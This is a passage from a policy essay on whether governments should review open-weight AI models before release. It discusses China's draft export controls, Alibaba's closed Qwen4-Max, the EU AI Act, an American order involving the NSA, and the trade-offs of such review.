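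Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed could have come much later, so the draft is a more plausible reason for it. But Alibaba also had a commercial reason, since other companies can't sell access to a model whose weights they don't have. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

The companies' restraint was still voluntary, because no law in force required them to remove the data or withhold the weights. But a company that expects a ban has less to gain from building something it may soon be unable to export. If the ministries drop or weaken the draft and Alibaba, for example, then publishes Qwen4-Max's weights, the threat of regulation probably mattered more to it than its own worries.

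Unlike voluntary promises, the threat has the advantage of applying to all Chinese developers at once. A company that removes attack skills from its model need not fear that a domestic rival will win foreign customers by keeping those skills, though foreign rivals remain free to do so.

### Acting before release, and what it costs

Governments can't recall published weights, so there is a strong case for reviewing the most dangerous models before publication. Article 93 of the AI Act gives the Commission far more control over a hosted model than over an open-weight one, yet the Act lets developers release either without approval. A short review would let officials test what people could do with the weights and require changes while those changes would still reach every copy.

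Such a review would hurt some developers more than others. If a small company's model stays competitive for six months before a better free one appears, a 30-day review uses up a sixth of that time. A large company with many products can withstand the delay. It may even welcome a rule that slows its open-weight competitors, because they hold down its prices.

Buyers in other countries would also be worse off. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, describes the uncertainty for Indian businesses that build on Chinese models. They could still use a closed Qwen model cheaply through Alibaba's API, but only as long as Alibaba offered it. Researchers who need the weights to study how a model works would have to ask the developer for access.

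Reviewing only a few models would reduce the number of safe ones wrongly flagged. Suppose that developers publish 100 models a year, that two are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If officials test all 100, they will flag an average of 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones. If they test only the ten most capable, and these include the two dangerous ones, they will still flag an average of 1.8 dangerous models but only 0.8 safe ones. Choosing the ten is difficult. Thresholds for size or computing power are easy to check, but these thresholds don't measure danger directly, and developers can design models to stay below them.

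A review would also be easier to trust if it were done by a body with no interest in hacking or in promoting domestic companies. Under the American order, the head of the NSA decides which models to cover, and the agency may be tempted to keep a useful flaw secret for spying instead of having it repaired. The order provides for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but outsiders can't judge those limits while the tests are classified.

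China's draft shows another risk. A government can use the same licence to keep dangerous tools from criminals or valuable technology from rivals, and a developer refused a licence might never learn which reason applied. Such abuse would be harder if the government published its criteria and its reasons for each refusal, and let developers appeal.

A country's own review cannot fully protect it, because someone abroad may publish an equally dangerous model without review. A careful check by Chinese officials before a Chinese company publishes its weights could do more good for users in Europe or India than any order their own governments could give afterwards. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that China published its draft as it made progress in talks with the United States on AI safety and on a way to notify each other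 of dangerous incidents. Those talks could also cover what each country tests for before it allows weights to be released.
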